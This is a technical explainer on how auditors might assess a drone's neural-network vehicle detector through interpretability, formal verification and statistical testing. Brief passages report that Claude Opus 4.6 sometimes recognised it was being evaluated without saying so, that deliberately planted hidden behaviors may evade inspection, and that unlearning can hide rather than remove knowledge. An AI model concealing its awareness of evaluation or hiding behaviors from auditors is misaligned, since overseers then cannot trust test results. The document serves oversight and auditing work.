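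Feature attribution methods assign each part of the input a share of the output, and many do so by making substantial changes to the input. Local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME), for example, makes many copies of a photograph with different patches blanked out and runs a detector on all of them. It then fits a linear formula that gives each patch a share of the detector's score. An engineer can check the formula by seeing how well it predicts the scores of blanked copies left out of the fit. LIME doesn't need the weights, so a program office could apply it to a detector whose contractor keeps the weights secret.

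Shapley values take more work to compute. Under the Department of Defense's definition, engineers train models on every combination of the other inputs and average how much adding the input in question changes the prediction. Dividing the photograph into only 20 patches would still leave them about a million models to train. For images, practitioners usually blank out patches instead of retraining, and try only a sample of the combinations.

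An engineer can test any of these explanations by changing the picture. Suppose the saliency maps of sunny photographs highlight the shadow beside each truck. The engineer paints out the shadow in 500 photographs, and the detection rate falls from 95% to 45%. Painting out an equally large strip of bare ground on the other side of the truck leaves the rate at 94%. The second test is needed because a painted photograph is unlike anything in the training data, so the paint itself could have caused the drop.

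Engineers can also apply the method to a network with random weights. If the maps from that network look just as convincing, they reflect the photograph or the method more than anything the detector learned.

Each map explains the detector's response to a single photograph. To explain the detector as a whole, researchers have tried to work out what its parts do.

### Reading the neurons

The neuron is the simplest part of a network to study. Researchers collect the inputs that produce its strongest activations, or outputs, and look for what these inputs have in common. The results were discouraging for years. One neuron in the image network Inception v1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). A common explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons.

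Many researchers train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned features from a much longer list. They check the result by rebuilding the original activations from the features, and by switching a feature off to see whether the output changes as the feature's description predicts. But the second network only approximates the first, and somebody would have to audit it too.

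Several groups returned to studying neurons directly in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that researchers can describe a language model's computations with as few neurons as learned features. On one grammar task, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behavior.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, and each is counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes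 the difference to better tools and more modern models.

The essay presents its thesis as a working hypothesis and the 90% as a rough figure from preliminary audits. The figure depends on what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as one concept growing offshoots. An auditor who had written down "detects iy" would have missed the neuron's response to "do it yourself".

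Cammarata's results on image networks are more relevant to the drone. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original Inception network were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were. Smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. A program office might therefore be able to ask for an architecture that is easier to interpret. But when Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy, so an auditor can't assume that an existing detector is interpretable.

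In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

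One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An earlier automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John. A list of the inputs that activate a neuron can therefore leave out what the neuron does.

The two figures measure different things. Cammarata counts how many functions a neuron pole has overall, while Shone and Dunlap count how often a neuron does two unrelated things at once. A neuron that responded to trucks in one photograph and cattle in the next could count against Cammarata's 90% without adding to Shone and Dunlap's count.

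The strongest objection so far concerns the number of neurons a reader would have to examine. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they examined in a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that a reader can ignore most neurons at any one moment. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

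At one minute per neuron, a person would need more than two working years to read the neurons behind a single token in the largest of these models. Software agents are much faster, and Goodfire uses them to write its descriptions. The result means that a network made of understandable parts can still be too large for anyone to understand as a whole. It doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

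The drone's detector has 25 million weights, and Qwen3-32B has about 1,300 times as many. The detector may therefore be one of the easier cases to inspect, though none of these studies examined an aerial detector.

### What an audit would need beyond this

In an audit of source code, a function that nobody can explain becomes an open item. An equivalent audit of weights would need a complete account of the network, because if 3% of the neuron poles in a detector remain unexplained, the fault could lie in them. The 2.9% rise in loss is an average over ordinary text, so it is weak evidence about rare inputs. An account of how the drone's detector handles 95% of vehicles could omit every fuel tanker.

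Some of the largest research groups have stopped treating a complete account of a model as their main goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the Google DeepMind team now prefers work it can test on concrete safety problems. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, toward monitoring models and finding the causes of specific misbehavior. Nanda's 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin suggests that these researchers would settle for picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, provided that other techniques fill the gaps. That may be a sensible target for safety research, but an auditor conducting a physical configuration audit would not approve a program after reading only 90% of it.

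A deliberate fault is even harder to find. Theorists have shown that no feasible inspection of a model would reveal certain hidden behaviors. A clean inspection report therefore can't prove that a supplier's detector has no hidden behaviors.

An audit would also need error rates for the explanations. Tigges and colleagues have gone furthest in measuring them. They gave a second model only the written description of a neuron and had it predict whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. They also switched neurons off, which made the original model's predictions worse, and substituted activations simulated from the descriptions. In the range where the neurons fire strongly, the simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage that a substitution could have repaired.

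These explanations come with measurements, which few others do, but telling a neuron's preferred passages from random text is fairly easy. If a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and its description wrongly predicts firing on 5% of the others, there will be about 50 false alarms for every correct prediction. For the drone, the useful test would be telling a truck from a shed of the same size, and the description of a "truck" neuron might do much worse on that.

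The inspection tools can also give wrong readings. Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs with the J-lens, a technique for translating a model's internal values into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that noisy data can corrupt the J-lens's readings, and built a version that discards the worst of the data and filters out spurious words. Engineers are used to instruments that need calibration, but they don't yet have the equivalent of a calibration certificate for these tools, with a known error on models like the one under audit.

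Finally, someone would have to connect the explanation to the requirement. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report, explains why this is hard for a network that reads handwritten digits. Nobody can define "all images of the digit 9" in terms of pixel values, so nobody can state exactly which inputs the network must get right. "All vehicles over lightly wooded ground" is no easier to define.

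Whether the drone meets its 90% requirement depends on the traffic it encounters as well as on the detector. The detector that missed every tanker found only 89.3% of vehicles because tankers made up 5% of the traffic. If they had made up 2%, the same weights would have found 92.1% and met the requirement. Even an auditor who understood the weights perfectly would therefore need field data to work out the detection rate.

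### Diagnosing a known fault

Inspecting the weights is much more useful when engineers already know something is wrong, because they have only one behavior to explain and can test the explanation directly.

The closest published case to the drone's shadows is TaxiNet, a network that estimates from camera images of a runway how far an aircraft is from the center line. Agogino and colleagues describe how researchers searched its inner layers for patterns of neuron activity that accompany recognizable features of the picture, then measured its accuracy on the images that matched each pattern. Accuracy was high on images with the pattern for the center line and poor on those with patterns for a shadow or dark skid marks. Knowing this, engineers can collect more images of shadowed runways or restrict where they use the network. For the drone, a similar search could have suggested scoring the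 overcast photographs separately.

Engineers can also inspect the weights to compare two versions of the same model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned language model (one given further training) with the same neuron in the original. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had deliberately trained into test models. This method works because further training starts from the existing weights, so the neurons stay in the same order. The neurons in two detectors trained separately from random weights would not match up this way, as the swapped neurons show. An auditor would also need the original model, which a contractor may not deliver.

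Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, and afterward it scores lower on tests of the subject. In the same study, Shone and Dunlap found through inspection that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The neurons in their study were less useful for detecting harmful text, and classifiers trained on labeled examples usually did better.

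Anthropic used inspection in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe a network's activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from that description. In the audit, the descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized that it was being evaluated without saying so, which matters to anyone relying on the test results. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, the researchers confirmed their findings by independent methods.

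A program office has to arrange this kind of access in advance. Because retraining can change a model's performance unpredictably, the Department of Defense recommends considering whether to keep diagnostic tools in the model after fielding, even though they add weight and need power and cooling. It also notes that the contract has to provide for these tools. If the contract gives the government only the detector's outputs, government engineers could still use LIME to investigate why the drone keeps missing trucks on cloudy days, but they would need the contractor's cooperation to inspect any of the model's neurons.

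## When can mathematics prove how a network behaves?

In formal verification, engineers write a property as a mathematical condition, such as "for every input in this range, the output is at most 0.7", and software uses the network's weights to calculate whether the condition holds. An auditor doesn't need to interpret the weights to use this method. A proof covers every input in the range, including those that no tester would have tried, which makes formal verification the main exception to the rule that auditors can learn little from weights.

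A run can end with a proof, with a counterexample (an input that violates the property), or with no answer because time ran out.

### Interval propagation by hand

The simplest method is interval propagation. The software replaces the input with a range and computes the range of every neuron, layer by layer. Take a network with one input and two neurons:

y = relu(2x − 1) + relu(1 − x)

Suppose x can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and the requirement is that y never exceeds 0.7.

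| Range of x | relu(2x − 1) | relu(1 − x) | Computed range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.7 |

The first pass bounds y by 0.8, which neither proves nor disproves the requirement. In fact y never reaches 0.8, because the first neuron is largest at x = 0.6 and the second at x = 0.4, and interval propagation adds the two maximums as if x could have both values at once. Splitting the range at 0.5 reduces this error. The bound is then at most 0.7 on each half, so the requirement holds for the whole range.

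The true maximum is 0.6. As an engineer splits the range more finely, the bound from interval propagation approaches 0.6 but never reaches it. Better methods keep a formula for each neuron instead of a range. When x is above 0.5, both neurons are positive, so y = (2x − 1) + (1 − x) = x, which is at most 0.6. The leading tools combine such formulas with repeated splitting, a procedure called branch and bound. Swapping the two neurons or rescaling one would change the weights file but not these bounds, apart from rounding.

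### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known early success concerned ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was large for certified avionics. As an experiment, engineers replaced the table with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 neurons in six hidden layers. Its five inputs were the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and its five outputs were scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side.

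Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out a fault between the tested points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) looked for proofs instead. Once each neuron's sum is fixed as positive or negative, the network reduces to ordinary linear equations. Checking every combination of signs for 300 neurons would mean about 2 × 10^90 cases. Their algorithm tried out a neuron's state only when necessary, and fixing about a tenth of the neurons often settled the rest.

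They checked ten properties, some on most of the networks and some on only one. One property was that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead under specified conditions. The 171 checks produced 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and five timeouts. Checking the slowest property on 41 networks took about four and a half days of computing.

Thirty-five of the counterexamples broke the same rule, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The engineers judged this behavior acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The remaining counterexample revealed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table, and the engineers planned to fix it by retraining. An auditor would also have to decide whether the network or the requirement is wrong, because a counterexample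 shows only that the two disagree.

The proofs covered only the network's advice. Whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision also depends on how the aircraft turns, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

### Success rates in 2026

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, including those that had timed out in 2017, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

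Thirteen tools competed. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%) of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its rate varied between groups of problems, as its results on six of them show.

| Network | Weights | Input values | Proofs | Counterexamples | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
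| Predictor of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 94% is not an estimate of how often a proof would succeed on a new network. Nearly a third of the problems concern text classifiers with about 4,000 weights, and the best tools now solve all of these problems. But the organizers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems had removed the images that a basic method could already verify.

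Most of the image problems concern local robustness, which means that the network's answer for a given photograph stays the same when every pixel value may change by a small amount. The 18 proofs for VGG-16 are less surprising than the network's size suggests, because some of the problems allowed only a single pixel to change. When so little can change, most neurons stay positive or stay negative, so the software has few neurons to split into separate cases.

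Proofs over larger regions take much longer. In one of the 2017 tests on an ACAS Xu network, making the region ten times wider in each direction raised the proof time from 6 seconds to about four hours.

Engineers can train a network to make proofs easier, but the published results fall far short of what the drone needs. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier trained to withstand changes of two steps on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel brightness. It labeled 83.5% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% of the test images that no such change would alter the correct label. When the same design was trained for changes of eight steps, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

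### Why some proofs never finish

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying networks of this kind is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it once, but deciding whether one exists is as hard as 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, a logic problem, the task is to decide whether a list of conditions can all hold together, where each condition requires at least one of three statements to be true.

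A network can compute these conditions. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − relu(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of a, b and c is 1, and equals 0 when all three are 0. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. No known method solves every 3-SAT problem in a time that stays below a fixed power of the problem's size.

That result is about the hardest cases, and many practical networks are much easier to verify. Still, a program office can't assume a verifier will finish in time, so a contract that requires a proof should state what happens if it doesn't.

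### Properties that pixels can't express

For ACAS Xu, "directly ahead" can be translated into ranges of distance and angle. "Contains a vehicle" can't be translated into pixel values in the same way, and neither can "is a handwritten 9". The training data in effect serve as examples of the requirement, as Agogino and colleagues point out, but verification software needs the requirement itself.

Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from a photograph that a person has already labeled. The competition included a simplified object detector. The property to be proved was that at least one box must still mark the same object after any small change to the image. The winning tool proved this in 66 of 72 cases.

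Those images were 52 pixels square. If the drone's images are 640 pixels square, they contain about 150 times as many values. One network in the competition, from Collins Aerospace, had roughly that many inputs. However, the tools found counterexamples to all six of its properties, so it provides no evidence that proofs are practical at that size.

Even a complete set of local proofs would miss the drone's known faults. The detector that relies on shadows would probably pass on sunny photographs, because changing each pixel by two steps doesn't remove a shadow. The detector that misses fuel tankers would pass too, because none of the photographs shows one. Proofs about camera movement can be just as narrow. In one group of problems, the tools had to prove that a network still recognized an indoor object when the camera moved, for example, a hundredth of a millimeter. A drone flying at 20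 meters per second covers that distance in half a microsecond.

Some researchers use a second network, called a generator, to define the images. In another group of problems, the generator takes a requested distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and draws a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. A separate network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two networks as one with five inputs and checks that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The best tools settled 20 of these 21 problems, eight of them with proofs. For the drone, a generator could draw trucks half hidden by trees, but the proof would cover only pictures that the generator can draw. A generator trained on photographs of a base without tankers might never draw one.

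### Proofs and computer arithmetic

Most verifiers reason about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the drone's processor rounds its results. At single precision, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Processors often change the order of additions to save time, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

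In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed that a correct proof about the exact network may not hold for the deployed one. They tested eight well-known verifiers on networks designed to expose this difference, and none reliably covered every way of running the networks.

For an ordinary network, a margin between the proven bound and the required limit helps protect against rounding errors. The proof above gave a bound of exactly 0.7, which leaves no margin. Splitting the upper half again at 0.55 lowers the bound to 0.65, and rounding errors in a network this small would be far smaller than the 0.05 difference. A margin is weaker protection against a dishonest supplier, who could design a network whose rounding errors grow large.

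Szász and colleagues expect reliable proofs to need strong assumptions about the machine, ideally that it always performs the same operations in the same order. The verifier could then follow that order and apply the same rounding rules. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) suggested networks that use whole numbers to avoid floating-point rounding. In either case, the program office would have to record the processor and its numerical software in the baseline, because changing them could invalidate the proof. An installed model can also differ from the trained one in ways other than rounding.

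Verifiers can have bugs, so the competition includes problems with known answers to catch them. Across the main track, α,β-CROWN gave one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organizers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, an auditor could ask for the same result from two independently written verifiers.

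### Requirements a functional audit could accept on proof

The Department of Defense already accepts analysis as a way to verify a requirement, and a proof is a form of analysis. Proof works best when the network's inputs are a few measured quantities and the requirement limits its output. Suppose the drone also carried a small network for avoiding other aircraft and another for predicting engine wear.

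| Requirement | Could an auditor accept a proof? |
|---|---|
| The avoidance network never reports "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is directly ahead within a stated distance | Yes, for the whole stated range |
| Predicted engine life never rises when a wear reading worsens | Yes, within stated ranges around listed readings |
| The detector still marks the truck in each of 500 listed photographs after any change of up to two brightness steps per pixel | Yes, for each photograph on which the verifier finishes with a proof |
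| The detector finds 90% of vehicles in daylight | No |

The auditor would still have to compare the formula with the wording of the requirement, and the range of inputs with the operating conditions. The auditor should also record every timeout as an open item and check what method the tool uses, because one competitor, SobolBox, reports that a property holds after searching only a sample of inputs. Its developer acknowledges that such results are not proofs.

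A 90% detection rate depends on which vehicles the drone encounters, so the contractor has to estimate it from a sample. Agogino and colleagues describe how formal methods can then use such estimates, by putting a network's measured error rates into a mathematical model of the whole system and proving properties of that model. If the detector misses 10% of vehicles in each frame, and misses in different frames are independent, it will miss a truck in three consecutive frames one time in a thousand. The calculation is correct, but independence is doubtful because all three frames show the same truck under the same cloud.

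## How does a functional audit judge a statistical requirement?

The functional auditor has to judge whether the contractor's sample of vehicles supports a 90% detection rate. Conventional software is easier to judge. The drone's position code always gives the same distance for the same altitude and camera angle, so one failed test means something is wrong. The contractor writes tests for each requirement, and the auditor checks that the code passed all of them.

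The detector will miss some vehicles in any realistic test, and the specification allows it to. If it misses 80 out of 1,000, no single miss breaches the specification, so the auditor has to judge all 1,000 results together. The contractor can't avoid this by testing every possible input. The Department of Defense considers comprehensive testing no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output.

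### What the requirement has to state

The drone's specification gives a threshold (90%), a confidence level (95%) and operating conditions, but an auditor would still have to guess what counts as finding a vehicle, who decides how many vehicles were there, and whether the 90% applies to each type of terrain or only to the total. A fuller specification would settle these points before test flights began.

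| Element | Wording that an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Metric | The share of vehicles for which the operator receives at least one mark within 10 meters during a pass, and the number of false marks per square kilometer |
| Operating conditions | Daylight, no cloud below the drone, 200 to 600 meters, open or lightly wooded ground, and a stated mix of vehicle types |
| Ground truth | Positions recorded by satellite-navigation receivers on the test vehicles |
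| Threshold | At least 90% of vehicles found, and at most one false mark per square kilometer |
| Confidence | 95%, with one pass over one vehicle counting as one trial |
| Subgroups | At least 80% found in each combination of ground and altitude band |

Several common metrics can make a poor detector look good. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. If 100 patches of ground out of 10,000 contain a vehicle, a detector that never marks anything is 99% accurate. Recall is the share of real vehicles that the detector finds, which is what the drone's 90% refers to. Precision is the share of its marks that are on real vehicles. A detector that finds 95 of the 100 vehicles and also marks 285 sheds and boulders has a recall of 95%, so it would pass a requirement that mentions only recall, even though its precision is 25%.

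Precision also depends on how many vehicles are in the area. Suppose the detector finds 90% of vehicles and makes one false mark per square kilometer. Where there are ten vehicles per square kilometer, nine of its ten marks are right. Where there is only one, fewer than half of its marks are right. Counting false marks per square kilometer avoids this problem.

Some developers combine precision and recall into a single F1 score, which treats the two as equally important. A detector with 90% precision and 60% recall has the same F1 score, 0.72, as one with the figures reversed. Soldiers searching for hidden artillery would probably not consider the two detectors interchangeable. The Department of Defense wants its testers to check that the metric used in training and testing reflects what users value.

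Ground truth is the record of what was actually there. Contractors often rely on people to label the test photographs, but people tend to miss the same half-hidden vehicles that a detector misses. Suppose 1,000 vehicles are present, the labelers mark 950 of them, and the detector finds 880 of those 950 and none of the others. The measured detection rate is 92.6%, but the true rate is 88%. Receivers on the vehicles would reveal the difference, but only for vehicles that the testers placed there themselves.

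### "As good as a human"

Users often prefer to ask for a detector that performs as well as a person. The Department of Defense gives "detects targets as well as humans" as an example of a requirement that is hard to test, because it doesn't specify whether the standard is the best human or the average one, or whether to compare typical performance or the worst mistakes. If three analysts find 96%, 91% and 83% of the vehicles in the same photographs, a detector that finds 90% matches their average but does worse than two of them. The analysts may also do worse at the end of a long shift.

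Comparing the detector with human analysts also requires a bigger test, because the human rate is as uncertain as the detector's. Suppose the detector and the analysts both have a true detection rate of 90% of vehicles, and the contractor wants an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the detector is no more than five percentage points worse. If the detector and the analysts look at different vehicles, each needs about 450 vehicles.

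The program office can make the requirement auditable by measuring human performance first. It could give a dozen trained analysts the same imagery and ten seconds per picture, then write their average score into the specification. The auditor then has a fixed threshold, and any argument about which humans the software should match takes place before the contract instead of during the audit.

### How many vehicles a test needs

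The simplest statistical test allows no misses. If a detector's true rate is p, and its results on different vehicles are independent, the chance that it finds n vehicles in a row is p multiplied by itself n times. The government wants a detector that is only just at the threshold to have at most a 5% chance of passing, so the number of vehicles has to satisfy

p^n ≤ 0.05

For p = 0.9, 28 vehicles are slightly too few, because 0.9^28 is 0.052. With 29 the chance falls to 0.047. A detector below 90% is even less likely to find 29 in a row, so the calculation only needs to cover a detector at exactly 90%. Showing 99% takes 299 successes in a row, and showing 99.9% takes 2,995. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials is three divided by the permitted miss rate.

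A 29-vehicle test with no misses allowed is short, but even a detector that truly finds 95% of vehicles has only a 23% chance of passing it. The contractor can improve its chances by agreeing in advance to a longer test that allows some misses. If two misses are allowed, the chance that a detector at exactly 90% passes is the sum of its chances of zero, one and two misses. For 61 vehicles these are 0.0016, 0.0110 and 0.0365, or 0.049 in total. For 60 vehicles the total is 0.053, which exceeds the 0.05 limit, so 61 is the minimum.

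| Vehicles in the test | Misses allowed | Chance that a 90% detector passes | Chance that a 95% detector passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 41% |
| 180 | 11 | 4.6% | 81% |

All four tests protect the government equally well, but they differ in how often they reject a detector that meets the requirement. A contractor that expects to reach 95% should therefore plan for about 180 vehicles, and one that expects only 91% should plan for thousands.

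The 95% confidence level describes the test and doesn't mean that a detector that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the requirement. Suppose contractors submit 100 detectors for the 29-vehicle test, of which 20 truly find 95% of vehicles and 80 find 89%. On average, 4.5 of the good detectors and 2.7 of the poor ones pass, so more than a third of those that pass are below the requirement. An auditor can't work out this share from the test results, because it depends on how good the submitted detectors were to begin with.

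### Frames from the same pass

The drone's camera can produce thousands of frames in an afternoon, which makes large samples look easy to collect. Suppose the contractor flies 30 passes, each over a different truck, and takes 100 frames on each pass. The detector finds the truck in 2,760 of the 3,000 frames, or 92%. If the results from each frame were independent, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that the true detection rate is at least 91%, and the requirement would be met.

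They aren't independent, because all 100 frames from a pass show the same truck in the same light. Statisticians measure the connection with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 when frames from the same pass are unrelated and 1 when they all give the same result. If v is the variance of a single result, the variance of the total for a pass of m frames is

m·v + m·(m − 1)·ρ·v = m·v·[1 + (m − 1)·ρ]

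The first term is the variance that independent frames would give, and the second comes from pairs of frames that succeed or fail together. The expression in square brackets is the factor by which this correlation increases the variance. With 100 frames per pass and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. The 3,000 frames therefore carry about as much information as 59 independent ones (3,000 ÷ 50.5). At that sample size, a score of 92% supports a lower bound of only 83% to 86% on the true rate, depending on the method of calculation.

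Taking more frames on each pass hardly helps. With 1,000 frames per pass, the contractor would have 30,000 frames, equivalent to about 60 independent ones. If the contractor instead spread the original 3,000 frames over 300 passes of ten frames each, they would be equivalent to about 545 independent ones.

An auditor can check for this problem without much statistics by asking for the score on each pass. If the frames were independent, most passes would score within about five points of 92%. With a correlation of 0.5, the typical spread is 19 points, so some passes might score 100% while others score 50%. If the contractor can supply only the overall total, the auditor cannot tell how much evidence it represents.

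### Weak subgroups

A good overall result can hide a poor result in a subgroup, as it did with the overcast photographs. Suppose a test includes 1,000 independent vehicles, and the detector finds 860 of the 900 on open ground and 65 of the 100 on lightly wooded ground. Its overall detection rate is 92.5%, which is enough to show a rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, but it misses more than a third of the vehicles on lightly wooded ground.

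Whether this breaches the specification depends on the wording. "Open or lightly wooded ground" could mean that the detector must reach 90% on each kind of ground, or on whatever mixture the testers chose. The auditor can't settle which meaning applies, and the contractor and the government will have opposite interests in the answer once the results are in.

Demanding the full threshold in every subgroup requires a large test that a good detector would probably fail. Two kinds of ground and four altitude bands make eight groups, so testing 180 vehicles in each takes 1,440. A detector that finds 95% of vehicles everywhere has an 81% chance of passing in any one group but only an 18% chance of passing in all eight. A lower threshold for the subgroups is more practical. Testing 60 vehicles per group, or 480 in total, and allowing up to six misses in each is enough to show a detection rate of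 at least 80% in each group with 95% confidence. The same detector would pass in all eight groups about 79% of the time.

The program office still has to choose the groups, and it should do so before seeing any results. An analyst who searches hundreds of small groups afterwards will find some with low scores by chance alone.

### Testing until something passes

Machine learning teams train many versions of a model, so the contractor may have many chances to pass. A detector whose true rate is exactly 90% has a 4.7% chance of finding 29 vehicles in a row. If the contractor trains 20 of these detectors and gives each an independent 29-vehicle test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.953^20, or about 62%. The contractor could then submit a detector that passed, with an entirely accurate report of its test.

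One remedy is to choose a single version before the test and submit only that one. Another is to make each test stricter by dividing the 5% by 20, which gives 0.25% per attempt. A detector then has to find 57 vehicles in a row to meet that limit. Either way, the auditor needs a record of every version the contractor tested, including the ones it abandoned.

Reusing the same test photographs causes a different problem. Engineers who see which vehicles their model missed can change the training until it finds them, even if they never train on those pictures, so the score rises faster than performance in the field. Keeping the test data secret would prevent this, although every result the testers report gives the engineers a little information about the data.

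### Very low failure rates

Under the rule of three, a contractor can run enough trials to verify an ordinary requirement but not an extreme one. Suppose the specification allowed the drone to mark an ambulance as a military vehicle no more than once in 100,000 encounters. To verify this, the contractor would need about 300,000 independent encounters with ambulances without a single mistake.

Civil aviation reached this limit decades ago. It commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement isn't absurdly strict.

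The same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for such a rate. They assumed a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to an average of ten billion hours between failures. A tester with one copy of the system would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

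Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a test without failures. If the system has run for T hours, the chance that it survives another t hours is

T ÷ (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one tenth. An observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before the odds of another billion were even.

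Engineers normally fix the faults they find, so software improves during testing, but the improvement slows. Littlewood and Strigini analyzed data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

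Butler and Finelli extended this kind of trend to the extreme rates. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one fix to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aviation requirement. At ten inputs per second, finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

### Replies to the argument

One response is to test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli accept that this works for a system that receives few inputs and processes each one quickly. If a system gets one input a month and a tester can run one every tenth of a second, 16 days would be enough. They think it helps little with flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second.

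In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge that much faster computers now let engineers simulate very long tests. They argue that the doubt moves to the equipment that feeds in the inputs and the method for deciding whether each output is right. This is a serious objection for a detector. The Department of Defense warns that trained models can react to details of simulated data that people and conventional software ignore. A contractor could render 300,000 pictures of ambulances over a weekend, but the test would show only how the detector handles simulated ambulances, and somebody would still have to show that real ones give the same results.

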